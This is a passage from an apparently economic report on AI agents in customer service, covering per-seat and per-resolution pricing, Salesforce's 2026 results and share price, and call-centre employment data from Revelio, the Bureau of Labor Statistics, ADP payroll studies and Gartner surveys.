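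Whether the vendor gains or loses depends mostly on how many requests the AI resolves for each seat the customer cancels. In this example the AI resolves 125 a month per cancelled seat, and at $1 each the vendor needs 250 to break even. A service worker who spends 17 minutes on a case can handle more than 500 a month, so an AI agent that really did the work of all 400 people would leave the vendor better off, as in the boot shop's case. The vendor loses when customers cancel seats for other reasons, such as weak sales, or when they buy the AI agent from a rival. If a rival supplied it here, the vendor would keep only $90,000, so it has a good reason to sell AI agents even though they reduce demand for its seats.

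Raising the price to $1.60 would add $30,000 to the customer's monthly bill. The customer could easily afford that, since 400 workers at the median American wage cost about $1.5 million a month. Competition between vendors will therefore keep the price far below the most the customer could pay.

### What AI companies charge

Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, recorded the prices that AI companies showed on their websites in mid-September 2026. The main sample is the Forbes AI 50, a yearly list of prominent AI companies, and includes those that published no price. It has 52 products because Gupta counted the developer services of OpenAI and Anthropic separately from their consumer apps.

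| Pricing method | What the customer pays for | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription with a usage quota | A flat fee, with a cap on use | 16 |
| Metered usage | Each unit of use, billed afterwards | 7 |
| Prepaid credits | A balance that use runs down | 2 |
| Seats plus extra usage | Each user, plus use above an allowance | 2 |
| Flat seats | Each user | 1 |
| Outcomes | Each successful result | 1 |
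| No published price | – | 23 |

Subscriptions with a quota make up 55% of the 29 products with a visible price. Gupta's explanation is that an ordinary program costs almost nothing to supply to one more user, while a language model costs money every time someone uses it, and some customers use it far more than others. A quota limits what the heaviest users can cost the vendor and lets customers know in advance what they will pay. Many vendors count the quota in credits they define themselves. If the model becomes cheaper to run, the vendor can leave the price and the number of credits unchanged and keep the savings.

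Of the 52 products, 23 (44%) have no published price, and about half of the companies selling them invite visitors to book a demonstration or call a salesperson. The share of all 52 products that use a quota is between 31%, if none of the 23 does, and 75%, if all of them do. Outcome pricing may also be more common in private contracts than on websites.

Some products combine several pricing methods, such as a seat with a bundle of credits, and are hard to classify. An independent coder classified 11 of the visible prices again and agreed with Gupta on eight. The other three were products of this kind. When Gupta tried every reasonable way of classifying the doubtful products, the share with quotas ranged from 45% to 61% and was always the largest. Gupta works at Stripe, which sells billing software, and left Stripe out of the sample.

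The more serious limitation for customer service is that the list includes makers of video, music and images, such as Runway, Suno and Midjourney, whose users have little in common with a service desk. The only company in the main sample that charges by outcome is Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service. Gupta also picked nine products with unusual pricing, and the three classed as outcome pricing (Intercom's Fin, Zendesk's AI agents and Salesforce's Agentforce) are all for customer service. Gupta argues that a price per result works only where both sides can observe the result and agree on who produced it. A closed service request meets that test better than a marketing slogan.

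Older software companies have mostly kept charging per seat and added charges for AI. GitHub, which sells tools to programmers, gives each seat an allowance of AI requests and charges for more. In some cases the seat price has since come to include the AI. Microsoft announced its Copilot assistant in July 2023 at $30 per user per month on top of an Office subscription, and by September 2026 it listed whole plans with Copilot built in at $18 to $32. The plans may differ in what they include, but the comparison is discouraging for a vendor that hoped to make up for revenue from lost seats with a large extra charge for AI.

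### Salesforce and Intercom change the unit

Intercom launched Fin, its AI agent, in March 2023 at 99 cents per resolution, and Gupta found the same price in September 2026, with a minimum of 50 resolutions a month. In August 2024, Zendesk, another seller of help-desk software, began charging for each request its AI resolves.

Salesforce has changed how it charges for AI agents several times. It launched Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, in the autumn of 2024 at $2 per conversation. The customer pays even if the conversation solves nothing, so this is closer to usage pricing, though Gupta classes it as outcome pricing. A shop also pays as much for a conversation that tracks a parcel as for one that settles a disputed refund. In May 2025, Salesforce added Flex Credits, which charged 10 cents for each action the AI agent took, such as looking up an order or changing a record. This made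 conversations with fewer than 20 actions cheaper.

Credits match the price to the work, but a manager setting a budget in January doesn't know how many actions customers will cause by December. Salesforce then offered the Agentic Enterprise License Agreement (AELA), a company-wide licence with a price set in advance. The fixed fee shifts the risk of heavy use from the customer to the vendor. Futurum Research's *Salesforce Q3 FY 2026* (2025) covered the progress of these agreements in December 2025.

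Salesforce also sells more expensive editions of its ordinary sales and service software with AI included. Salesforce (2026) reported in its August results that new orders for these editions had more than doubled in a quarter. The company first charged for AI separately, but two years later it was selling a good deal of it as part of the licences customers already bought.

### Disputes over what counts as a resolution

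The totals for the boot shop's 100 requests vary greatly with the unit used. The AI agent closed 70 requests but solved only 50. Of the 20 customers whose requests were closed but not solved, 12 came back and 8 gave up. The table assumes five actions per request.

| Price | Bill for 100 requests | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| $2 per conversation | $200.00 | $4.00 |
| 10 cents per action | $50.00 | $1.00 |
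| 99 cents per closed request | $69.30 | $1.39 |
| 99 cents per closed request without repeat contact | $57.42 | $1.15 |
| 99 cents per solved problem | $49.50 | $0.99 |

The last three rows have the same price and differ only in how they define a resolution. If the contract counts every customer who leaves without asking for a person, the shop pays 40% more than if it counts only solved problems. A manager who negotiated 10% off the price but accepted this broader definition would pay $62.37, more than the full price under the definition that excludes repeat contact. The contract can't really use the cheapest definition, because neither side can tell which 8 customers gave up.

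A vendor that charges per conversation or per action also earns more when its AI agent fails, because the 12 customers who come back start new conversations. Charging per resolution removes that incentive only if the vendor knows that they came back. If a customer chats on Monday and telephones on Thursday, the company that runs the chat may count Monday's conversation as a success.

Some disputes have nothing to do with quality. With the $180 boots, the vendor can fairly say that its software did nearly all the work, and the shop can fairly say that a supervisor had to finish it by approving the refund. If another customer asks for a refund on day 91 and the AI agent correctly refuses, the customer leaves unhappy, but the shop got what it wanted and may owe 99 cents. The shop may also pay for answers that customers used to find on a free help page.

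Gupta lists similar risks. The definition of a success can change, the buyer and seller can disagree about who achieved it, and someone may game the rule that detects it. The proposed remedy is to record, for every charge, the version of the definition that applied and evidence that the buyer can inspect. Nobody has tested this design, and the seller would still define and measure the success it charges for. A shop could check by following up a random sample of the conversations on its bill. In this example, it would find that about one in six customers had come back.

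### The fall in software shares

Investors began 2026 worried that tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programmer, would let firms cheaply build their own replacements for the software they rent. They also worried that AI would shrink the workforce, and with it the revenue of software companies that charge per user. People in the market called the combined fear the "SaaSpocalypse". The two threats are separate, because a firm could build its own customer database and keep all its service workers, or dismiss half of them and keep renting the database.

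Sunil (2026), in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, reports that the S&P 500's index of software and services companies fell by more than 26% from late January to its low in April. From July to September it made its largest quarterly gain since 2020, and on 6 October it reached its highest level since November 2025. To pass its late-January level, it had to rise by more than 35% from the April low.

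Higher expected profits explain part of it. At the end of March, analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow by 13.8% in 2026, and by October they expected 20.6%. Strong results from Salesforce and ServiceNow, which sells software for IT help desks and other internal services, also helped.

But the index covers much more than service software. The largest gains Sunil mentions came from the security companies CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, whose shares had all at least doubled over the year because firms were spending more to protect themselves in the age of AI. Accenture, whose results also helped the sector, is mainly a consultancy. Gains like these can lift the index to a new high while shares in companies that sell per-user licences to service desks are still well below their old prices.

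In late October, ServiceNow gave investors a cautious forecast, and its shares fell 19%. By 20 November, they had lost almost 43% since January, according to *Salesforce Aktie* (2026), an article on the German investment site aktiencheck.de.

Salesforce had three bad days in the same period:

| Date | Likely cause | Change in Salesforce's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Late October | ServiceNow's cautious forecast | −6% |
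| 17 November | Technology outages, and fund managers making room for Anthropic's share sale | −9.5% |
| 3 December | Salesforce's own forecast | −4.9% |

Salesforce had published no results before the first two falls. On 17 November, investors reportedly feared that software companies would be easy targets for people who misuse AI, and some funds sold software shares to raise money for Anthropic's stock market debut. Neither reason has much to do with how many seats a call centre needs. The fall took a leading fund of software shares to its lowest level in over three months, according to 每经网's *美国软件公司股价下跌，赛富时下跌5.7%* (2026), a Chinese market bulletin. The fall came six weeks after the October high.

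### Salesforce's results in December

Salesforce published its results for the three months to October on 2 December. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion, 13% more than a year earlier. Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce had bought in the meantime, contributed $470 million of this. Excluding Informatica, revenue grew by about 9%.

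Even that figure includes some growth that Salesforce bought. In August, the company expected two more purchases, Contentful and Fin, to add $200 million by the end of January. If half of that came in the October quarter, the rest of the company grew by about 8%. That is a little faster than in the quarter to July 2026, when growth without Informatica was between 6% and 7%. It is also close to the 9% that Salesforce (2025) reported for the October quarter a year earlier, before the company owned any of the three. A company whose customers were cancelling seats in large numbers would struggle to grow at these rates.

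Earnings per share are a poor guide to Salesforce's performance. Diluted earnings per share rose 13% although net income fell 2.5%, because the company spent $25 billion buying back its own shares and so divided its profit among about 14% fewer of them.

*Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on the day of the results. Many headlines used that number. The shares recovered most of the loss within hours and closed the next day at $182.88, down 4.93%, according to *Kein Ende der Software-Sorgen* (2026). That article is also from aktiencheck.de, which discloses that its staff or managers own Salesforce shares.

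The cause was the forecast for the next quarter. Salesforce expected revenue of $12.14 to $12.29 billion, or growth of 8–10%, while analysts had expected $12.34 billion. The middle of the company's range was only 1% below that, and Salesforce said exchange rates would reduce the quarter's revenue by about $50 million. The slowdown from 13% growth also partly reflects the purchase of Informatica, which Salesforce completed in November 2025. From the forecast quarter on, the year-earlier figure includes most of Informatica's revenue, so the purchase adds little to growth. Analysts already knew this when they made their forecasts. They were more likely to worry about contracts, since Salesforce expected the revenue already under contract for the following 12 months to grow by 9%, down from 14%.

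Days before Salesforce reported earnings, an analyst told MarketWatch (*Salesforce earnings will give a status check*, 2026) that results even modestly above expectations should be enough to lift the shares. Salesforce beat the revenue forecast by more than 1%, but the shares fell.

### The missing AI figure

Salesforce's December results gave no revenue figure for Agentforce, although the company had published one in each of the four previous quarters. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company instead gave a count of "Agentic Work Units", its term for tasks its AI agents complete. It counted 7.2 billion in the quarter, up from 4 billion in the previous one. In August, however, Salesforce had put the previous quarter's count at 3.2 billion. It has since recalculated that figure, so the count is hard to compare over time, and it does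 not measure what customers pay.

The last published revenue figure, from August, was more than $1.5 billion in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of a software firm's subscriptions at a given date. That was up over 240% from a year before, but only about 3% of Salesforce's expected revenue for the year. Salesforce widened the definition that quarter to include other products, among them Slackbot, the AI assistant in its messaging service, which may account for part of the rise from $1.2 billion three months earlier.

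Companies tend to stop reporting a figure when it no longer makes them look good, but Salesforce may have had a more innocent reason. It increasingly sells AI inside its ordinary licences, so it is hard to say how much of a $200 seat is for AI. Earlier in the year, Salesforce (2026) had reorganised its revenue reporting into two main categories, one of them called "Agentforce Apps", because it had built Agentforce into all its applications. If a customer dropped 400 ordinary seats and upgraded the other 600 to a more expensive edition with AI, both changes would now appear in a single line of revenue.

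The August figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the company's growth came from Agentforce. If Agentforce's recurring revenue more than tripled to $1.5 billion, it added about $1.1 billion in a year, or 2–3% of the company's revenue. Growth without Informatica was 6–7%, so the rest of the business contributed about 4%. If customers moved some of their spending from ordinary seats to Agentforce, AI added less than the estimate suggests and the rest of the business did better.

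Revenue can grow by 4% even if the number of seats falls. A vendor that sells 5% fewer seats and charges 10% more for each increases its revenue by 4.5%. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told analysts in December that seats were "durable", but the company did not publish a count that would let them check.

### What a share price can show

A share price is a forecast of a company's future profits, adjusted for how long investors must wait for them and how risky they are. A simple formula makes the relation clear. If a company pays out D next year, its payments grow at a rate g forever, and investors require a yearly return of r, the share is worth:

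D / (r − g)

With r at 9% and g at 5%, a share is worth 25 times next year's payment. If investors lower their estimate of growth to 3.6%, its value falls 26%, to 18.5 times the payment. The drop between January and April is therefore what one would expect if investors thought software companies' profits would keep growing, but about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly.

The shares would have fallen by the same amount if investors had kept their growth forecast but required a return of 10.4% because software seemed riskier, or if they had thought there was roughly a one-in-four chance that AI would make the companies worthless and had changed nothing else. The price alone isn't enough to tell which of these beliefs caused the fall, and investors may hold all of them in different proportions. Analysts disagreed, and in mid-November their estimates of what Salesforce's shares should cost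 ranged from $165 to $475.

Differences between companies are more informative than the level of the whole market, because changes in interest rates or general mood affect most companies at once. While security companies doubled in value, Salesforce lost about 27% over the year and ServiceNow more than 40%. Investors seem to think that AI increases demand for security software and threatens software that firms rent per user. Share prices are a useful summary of what investors expected, but those expectations changed a lot in a few months. The index was at its low in April and at its high for the year in October, while Salesforce's revenue growth excluding Informatica changed by perhaps two or three percentage points.

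Share prices also don't show what happens to service jobs. The vendor in the opening example would lose 40% of its income if a rival supplied its customer's AI agent, but the vendor would gain if it supplied the AI itself for more than $1.60 a resolution. The 400 workers would lose their jobs in both cases. Salesforce's share price could rise because firms are keeping their service workers or because they are replacing them with Agentforce.

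### Overdone, or early

People who think the fears were overdone can point to the revenue. Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial, an investment firm, told reporters in October that AI had been "more of an enabler" than a disruptor for many software companies. Bill McDermott, who runs ServiceNow, argues that AI depends on business software and doesn't replace it. Benioff agreed in August. *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'* (Millward, 2026) quotes him as saying that "usage is exploding", because AI agents were calling on Salesforce's applications six times as often. This fits the theory of switching costs, since a firm that finds it expensive to move its records will connect new AI agents to the old database.

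However, calls to the software could multiply while paid seats fall, because an AI agent that looks up an order makes a call that a service worker with a paid seat used to make. Use could also grow without a matching rise in payment through ChatGPTforce, which Salesforce announced with its December results and which lets staff work with Salesforce's data through ChatGPT. Salesforce says its existing permissions and controls still apply, so it keeps the records and many of the rules. But its customers' employees would be working in OpenAI's product, which gives OpenAI more influence over what those customers pay for.

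The way firms buy software is a strong argument for the view that the fears were merely early. Suppose every customer signs for three years, a third of the contracts end each year, and each customer cuts its seats by 40% on renewal. The vendor's seat revenue then falls by about 13% of its original level each year, and the full 40% fall takes three years to appear. A customer that cut its service staff in 2026 may still be paying for their seats in 2028. Benioff told analysts that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts across all types of customer. Longer contracts protect its revenue, but they also delay any evidence that customers need fewer seats.

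Salesforce's own behaviour is mixed evidence on whether demand for software seats will last. It cut its support staff by 44%, and a customer that did the same would need far fewer service seats. In 2026, it also agreed to pay $3.6 billion for Fin, the AI agent priced per resolution, and $2.7 billion for Cresta, which automates customer service. Spending so much on products that replace the people who use those seats may suggest that its managers were not certain the seats would last. But the purchases could also be a sensible way to sell more to customers who are staying. The rating agency S&P lowered Salesforce's credit rating in early November, citing its acquisitions and its payments to shareholders.

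The pace of adoption is uncertain too. In August, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* reported that customers doubted whether their data and organisations were ready for AI agents. According to aktiencheck.de, citing the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI was almost 20% below its internal revenue target in early December because consumers and companies were spending less than expected. Investors took this as bad news for software companies that hope to sell AI, but it could equally help those companies sell per-user licences, because firms that buy less AI are likely to keep more staff.

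Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, said in October that the collapse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. The revenue figures support her, since they rule out a sudden loss of seats in 2026, but they would look much the same in the first year of a slow loss. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI programming a greater threat to older software firms. By then, many of the contracts that customers signed before they had AI agents will also have come up for renewal, and the number of seats they keep will be better evidence than share prices.

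## Employment data for customer-service work

Governments, payroll companies and data firms all count jobs, but they count different jobs in different places, and their results seem to conflict. For example, call-centre employment worldwide has been falling since the end of 2023, but the outsourcing industry is still growing in the Philippines, which overtook India about 15 years ago as the largest employer of call-centre workers.

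### Call centres worldwide

The broadest count comes from Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). Revelio, which sells workforce data, builds its headcounts mainly from the career histories people post on professional networking sites and sorts their job titles into occupations.

By Revelio's count, employment in the world's call centres has fallen 5.3% since its peak in December 2023. Revelio has made 70 quarterly year-on-year comparisons since 2009, and only the latest eight show a fall. The most recent fall was the steepest. If the figures run to the middle of 2026, employment has shrunk by about 2% a year on average, which is slow for a job that many people expected AI to eliminate.

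The decline began in high-income countries, around the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work. Since the release of ChatGPT, it has stalled or fallen while other office jobs have kept growing. A weak economy would probably have hurt both, so the cause is more likely specific to call centres. AI is the obvious candidate, but better self-service apps would have a similar effect.

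Revelio also looked at where call-centre workers in these middle-income countries went when they changed jobs. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, software and data, or "customer success" (helping business clients get value from a product), where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, and about four in ten went into other kinds of work. These figures cover only people who found a new job and listed it online, so they probably overstate the whole group's prospects.

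Online profiles can also be slow to show job losses, because people may not update them for months after losing a job. Call-centre workers are less likely than engineers to have a profile, especially in poorer countries, so a firm that counts workers from profiles has to estimate how many it is missing. If the share of missing workers stays the same, the trend is still right, but if jobs move to places where fewer workers have profiles, the count can fall even though the jobs still exist.

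### The Philippines and India

Rogelberg's August 2026 Fortune article, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*, reports the opposite trend. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. He explains this by the Jevons paradox, named after an English economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use by making its energy cheaper. In Slok's view, AI makes each customer conversation cheaper, so companies pay for more of them.

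Slok's figures come from the IT & Business Process Association of the Philippines, the industry's own body. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, gives a more exact total from the same association, about 1.9 million workers at the end of 2025, and a forecast of 1.96 million for the end of 2026. That would be an increase of 60,000, or 3%. Doubling in nine years took growth of about 8% a year, so the forecast growth is less than half the earlier rate.

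In 2022 the association aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028, but it now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The low end of that range is below the industry's current employment. The association's president, Jack Madrid, blamed AI adoption, changes in what buyers want and competition from other countries.

The Philippine and global figures can both be right, because employment can grow in one country while the world total shrinks. Sellers cites an estimate by the analyst firm Cavell of 15.3 million contact-centre workers worldwide in 2025, which would put the Philippine share at no more than about 12%. If Philippine employment has grown 8% since the end of 2023 while the world total has fallen 5.3%, employment everywhere else must have fallen by about 7%.

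The association and Revelio also count different jobs. The association includes IT support and back-office work, such as processing documents, as well as call centres, although Slok calls all of it call-centre employment. Revelio counts only call-centre jobs, and found that other office work in middle-income countries was still growing. The association's total for the Philippines could therefore rise even if the number of people answering customers' calls had stopped growing. A separate count of those people, made the same way every year, would show whether it had.

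Growth in the Philippines does not show that AI increased the demand for service either, because American firms may be moving work there. Rogelberg puts the average monthly wage of an American call-centre worker at about $2,866, while Filipino workers earn between $243 and $1,948, so a firm can cut its costs by moving work even without AI. AI may also make the move easier. On the shopping platform described earlier, customers who did not speak English were more satisfied with Filipino workers who had AI translation.

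For India, Slok relies on the unemployment rate, which fell from around 7% in 2021 to 6% in July 2026. The Philippine rate fell from 9% to about 5% over the same period. He argues that AI would have raised both rates if it were displacing office workers on a large scale. But 2021 was a pandemic year, when unemployment was unusually high, and outsourcing is a small part of either economy. The Philippines has a labour force of roughly 50 million. If its outsourcing industry dismissed 5% of its 1.9 million workers and none found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. A similar loss would be even harder to see in India, where the labour force is much larger. The unemployment rate could fall for many reasons while call centres shrank, so it is weak evidence for or against job losses in Indian services.

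### The outsourcing providers

A few very large outsourcing providers do much of this work. Teleperformance, now called TP, employed about 500,000 people in 100 countries in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That is about a quarter as many as the whole Philippine outsourcing industry employs.

TP aims to save €150 to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, Revelio Labs reports. That is €300 to €340 per employee. If a worker costs TP €10,000 a year on average and all the savings came from job cuts, the company would lose 15,000 to 17,000 people, or about 3% of its staff. The chief executive of TaskUs, a smaller provider, has said that AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%, but that is a claim about what the technology could do, whereas TP's target is a near-term plan for the whole company.

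An outsourcing provider's headcount is an unreliable sign of what AI does to jobs. It rises when the provider buys a rival or when a client outsources calls it used to answer itself. In the second case, the total number of service workers may fall even though the provider is hiring.

### The official American count

US government figures cover the whole country, including people who have never posted an online profile. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 2,666,000 customer service representatives in 2025. Its figure for 2023 was 2,859,000, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). If the two figures are comparable, the United States lost 193,000 of these jobs, almost 7%, in two years. The Bureau relies on surveys and revises its methods, so changes between years are only approximate.

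The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the occupation will lose another 141,800 jobs, or 5%, by 2035, which is fewer than it seems to have lost in the last two years. One reason is that the projections assume technology will advance at about its historical pace, according to the Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026). The Bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster. It considered making larger adjustments for AI but had no data on how the effects would differ between industries. The 5% projection therefore assumes that AI will change office work about as quickly as earlier technology did.

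Even in that scenario, office and administrative support would lose 752,100 jobs, more than any other major group of occupations. Almost one in five of the lost jobs would be in customer service.

Although the occupation is shrinking, the Bureau also expects 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives, all to replace people who leave. That is 15% fewer than the 341,700 a year it had projected a year earlier (Contact Center Pipeline, 2025).

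### How a call centre shrinks without layoffs

A hiring freeze shrinks a call centre faster when more of its workers leave. The Contact Center Pipeline article, written by a consultancy, puts turnover in American contact centres at 30% to 45% a year and estimates that employers need more than 750,000 replacements annually. That is far more than the Bureau's 289,500 openings, mainly because the Bureau leaves out people who move from one call centre to another. Turnover is also high in Japan. FACTA's *全国3位のコールセンター集積地／札幌は「AI雇用消滅」の近未来予想* (2026), on call centres in Sapporo, gives a rate of over 30%, compared with about 14% for all Japanese industries. A former manager told the magazine that one new worker received so much abuse from customers on the first day that they never came back.

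Suppose a centre has 1,000 workers and 30% of them leave each year. To stay the same size, it has to hire 300 people a year. The table shows what happens if it hires fewer.

| People hired each year | Staff after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 250 | 950 | 915 | 891 |
| 150 | 850 | 745 | 672 |
| None | 700 | 490 | 343 |

With a complete hiring freeze, the centre loses a fifth of its staff in under eight months and half in less than two years. To shrink by 2% in a year, about the pace of the global decline, it only has to hire 280 people instead of 300, a change its remaining workers might hardly notice.

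A hiring freeze shrinks the workforce more slowly than in the table, because new workers are the most likely to leave and the freeze stops more of them from arriving. Suppose the centre's 250 newest workers account for 120 of the 300 departures a year. The other 750 then lose 180 a year, or 24%. After a year without hiring, only longer-serving workers are left, and if they keep leaving at 24%, the centre has 532 people after two years instead of 490. People also resign less often when other employers have stopped hiring. A firm that counted on turnover to make its cuts may then have to wait longer or dismiss people.

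Layoff announcements don't include hiring freezes. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effect on the wider American economy may also be showing up as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

### Young workers in the payroll records

If firms are shrinking by hiring less, young workers should be affected first because they depend most on new jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this pattern in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month.

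The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, using ratings other researchers had produced with GPT-4. Customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and software developers. The less exposed groups include cleaners, cooks and nurses.

They then compared people of the same age in different occupations. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 0.89 / 1.10, or 81%, of what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other three, which gives the study's headline gap of 19%. About half of the gap comes from the fall in employment in the exposed groups, and the rest comes from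 growth in the others. With data to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, so the data showed no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

The headline figures combine many occupations, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues also charted customer service separately. In slides from January 2026, they described the pattern as similar to that for young software developers, whose employment had fallen by about 20%. Those data end in September 2025. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by other Stanford economists, reproduces the chart and notes that employment of older customer-service workers was stable or rising.

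Using Anthropic's data on what people ask its AI to do, the researchers found that employment losses were concentrated in occupations where people handed whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly used AI to improve their own work. In Anthropic's newer data, customer service is one of the occupations where handing over whole tasks is most common.

In occupations with few university graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs also appeared among workers up to 30. Customer service jobs usually require a high school diploma, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so experience may protect service workers less than it protects, for example, software developers.

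The fall in employment came from reduced hiring. Since 2022, workers in both exposed and less exposed occupations have left their firms at a lower rate. Among young workers, that rate dropped at least as much in the most exposed jobs, so layoffs cannot explain the employment gap between more and less exposed jobs. Base pay has changed little, but the records leave out bonuses, which matter in many call centres.

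Young customer-service workers are also too few for their job losses to show up in broader figures. They made up 2.7% of all employed Americans aged 22 to 25 between 2018 and 2021, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*. If a fifth of their jobs disappeared, total employment in that age group would fall by only about half a percent.

### Interest rates and pandemic hiring

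The study's critics accept that young people in exposed jobs are struggling, but not that AI is the reason. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, note that almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. They find it implausible that firms across the economy could have redesigned their work around AI so fast. They blame interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve raised by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Firms tend to hire less when borrowing costs more.

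Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why young people in jobs exposed to AI did so much worse. Many jobs sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, have little exposure to AI. When the researchers adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed groups hardly changed, at about 18 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

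The critics have the better argument about the early months. The SIEPR review reports that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the decline among young workers was not notable until 2024. By then AI was much better and many more firms were using it. AI probably had little to do with the first part of the fall in customer-service employment, but interest rates alone do not explain the part that came after rates stopped rising well.

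Another explanation is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected for it. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs did rise by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. This relative level has since fallen by about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below where it was in 2018–2019. The pandemic rise had fully reversed by November 2022, so if over-hiring were the only cause, the decline should have stopped then. But these figures combine all exposed occupations, and service desks that grew rapidly with online shopping may have taken longer to reverse their over-hiring.

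Adjusting for education weakens the result more than adjusting for interest rates does. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to about 9 points and left it only weakly significant. This could mean that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduates' jobs. It could also mean that AI is best at what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

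The payroll data may also exaggerate the gap. From 2022 to 2024, it was 13 percentage points in ADP's records but 2 points in a large government survey, and the survey's figure could be due to chance. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. ADP's records overrepresent large firms, and some young people may have found work at smaller firms that the study does not cover.

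### Offshoring

Offshoring is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out in customer service. When an American firm closes a service desk in Ohio and opens one in Manila, its American payroll shrinks just as it would if AI had taken the calls. If the firm moves the work gradually, by not replacing people who leave in Ohio, young workers lose most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at jobs that people cannot do remotely and found that young workers also did worse in the ones more exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist. They conclude that offshoring and remote work are not the only cause. But their test is weak evidence about telephone support, which people can do remotely and which firms have been moving abroad since the 1990s.

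The global count is more useful here because offshoring moves jobs between countries. That could explain why call-centre employment fell first in rich countries and kept growing in the Philippines, but it would leave the world total roughly unchanged. Revelio's count of that total has fallen by 5.3%. Offshoring could produce that fall only if workers in the countries gaining the jobs are less likely to appear in Revelio's data, or if firms used fewer people after the move. It is quite possible that firms used fewer people, since a firm that moves its service desk has to redesign the work anyway and may install AI at the same time.

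## Surveys of firms and forecasts

Employment counts don't show why a firm's service staff has shrunk, so some researchers ask its managers. Gartner, an American business research and advisory company, surveyed heads of customer service in autumn 2025 and again in summer 2026.

### Two surveys of service leaders

Gartner surveyed 321 service leaders around the world in September and October 2025. Because of AI, 31% "have implemented, or are planning, frontline workforce reductions through layoffs" in the period up to March 2027 (Gartner, 2026). This figure combines layoffs that had already happened with those planned for the next year and a half. In the same survey, only 20% had already reduced their service staff because of AI (Gartner, 2025).

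The later survey covered 275 leaders in July and August 2026. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% had cut their service staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over the previous 18 months.

| What leaders reported | Autumn 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had cut service staff because of AI | 20% | 21% |
| Had made or planned front-line layoffs because of AI | 31% | – |
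| Were reducing front-line staff through attrition | 63% | – |
| Had frozen hiring | – | 45% |
| Used forced reductions | – | 20% |
| Were moving workers to other roles in service | 75% | 71% |

The share of firms that had cut staff hardly changed between the surveys, although AI improved a lot in those months. With samples this small, each percentage could be off by four or five points by chance, so a modest rise could have gone unnoticed.

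Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In 2025, 63% of leaders were reducing front-line staff through attrition, but 55% said that staffing was stable. At least 18% must have given both answers, and they had probably only planned the reductions or just begun them. In 2026, 45% had frozen hiring but only 21% had cut staff because of AI. A complete freeze shrinks a call centre within months, so either many of these freezes were new or partial, or managers did not attribute the job losses to AI.

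### An average cut of 3.5%

If 21% of firms cut their staff by an average of 16.7% and AI led to no cuts at the others, the average cut across all 275 firms is 3.5% (0.21 × 16.7%), or a little over 2% a year. Revelio's count of the world's call-centre jobs has fallen at about the same pace, but that may be a coincidence, because 3.5% is an average for these firms, not an industry total.

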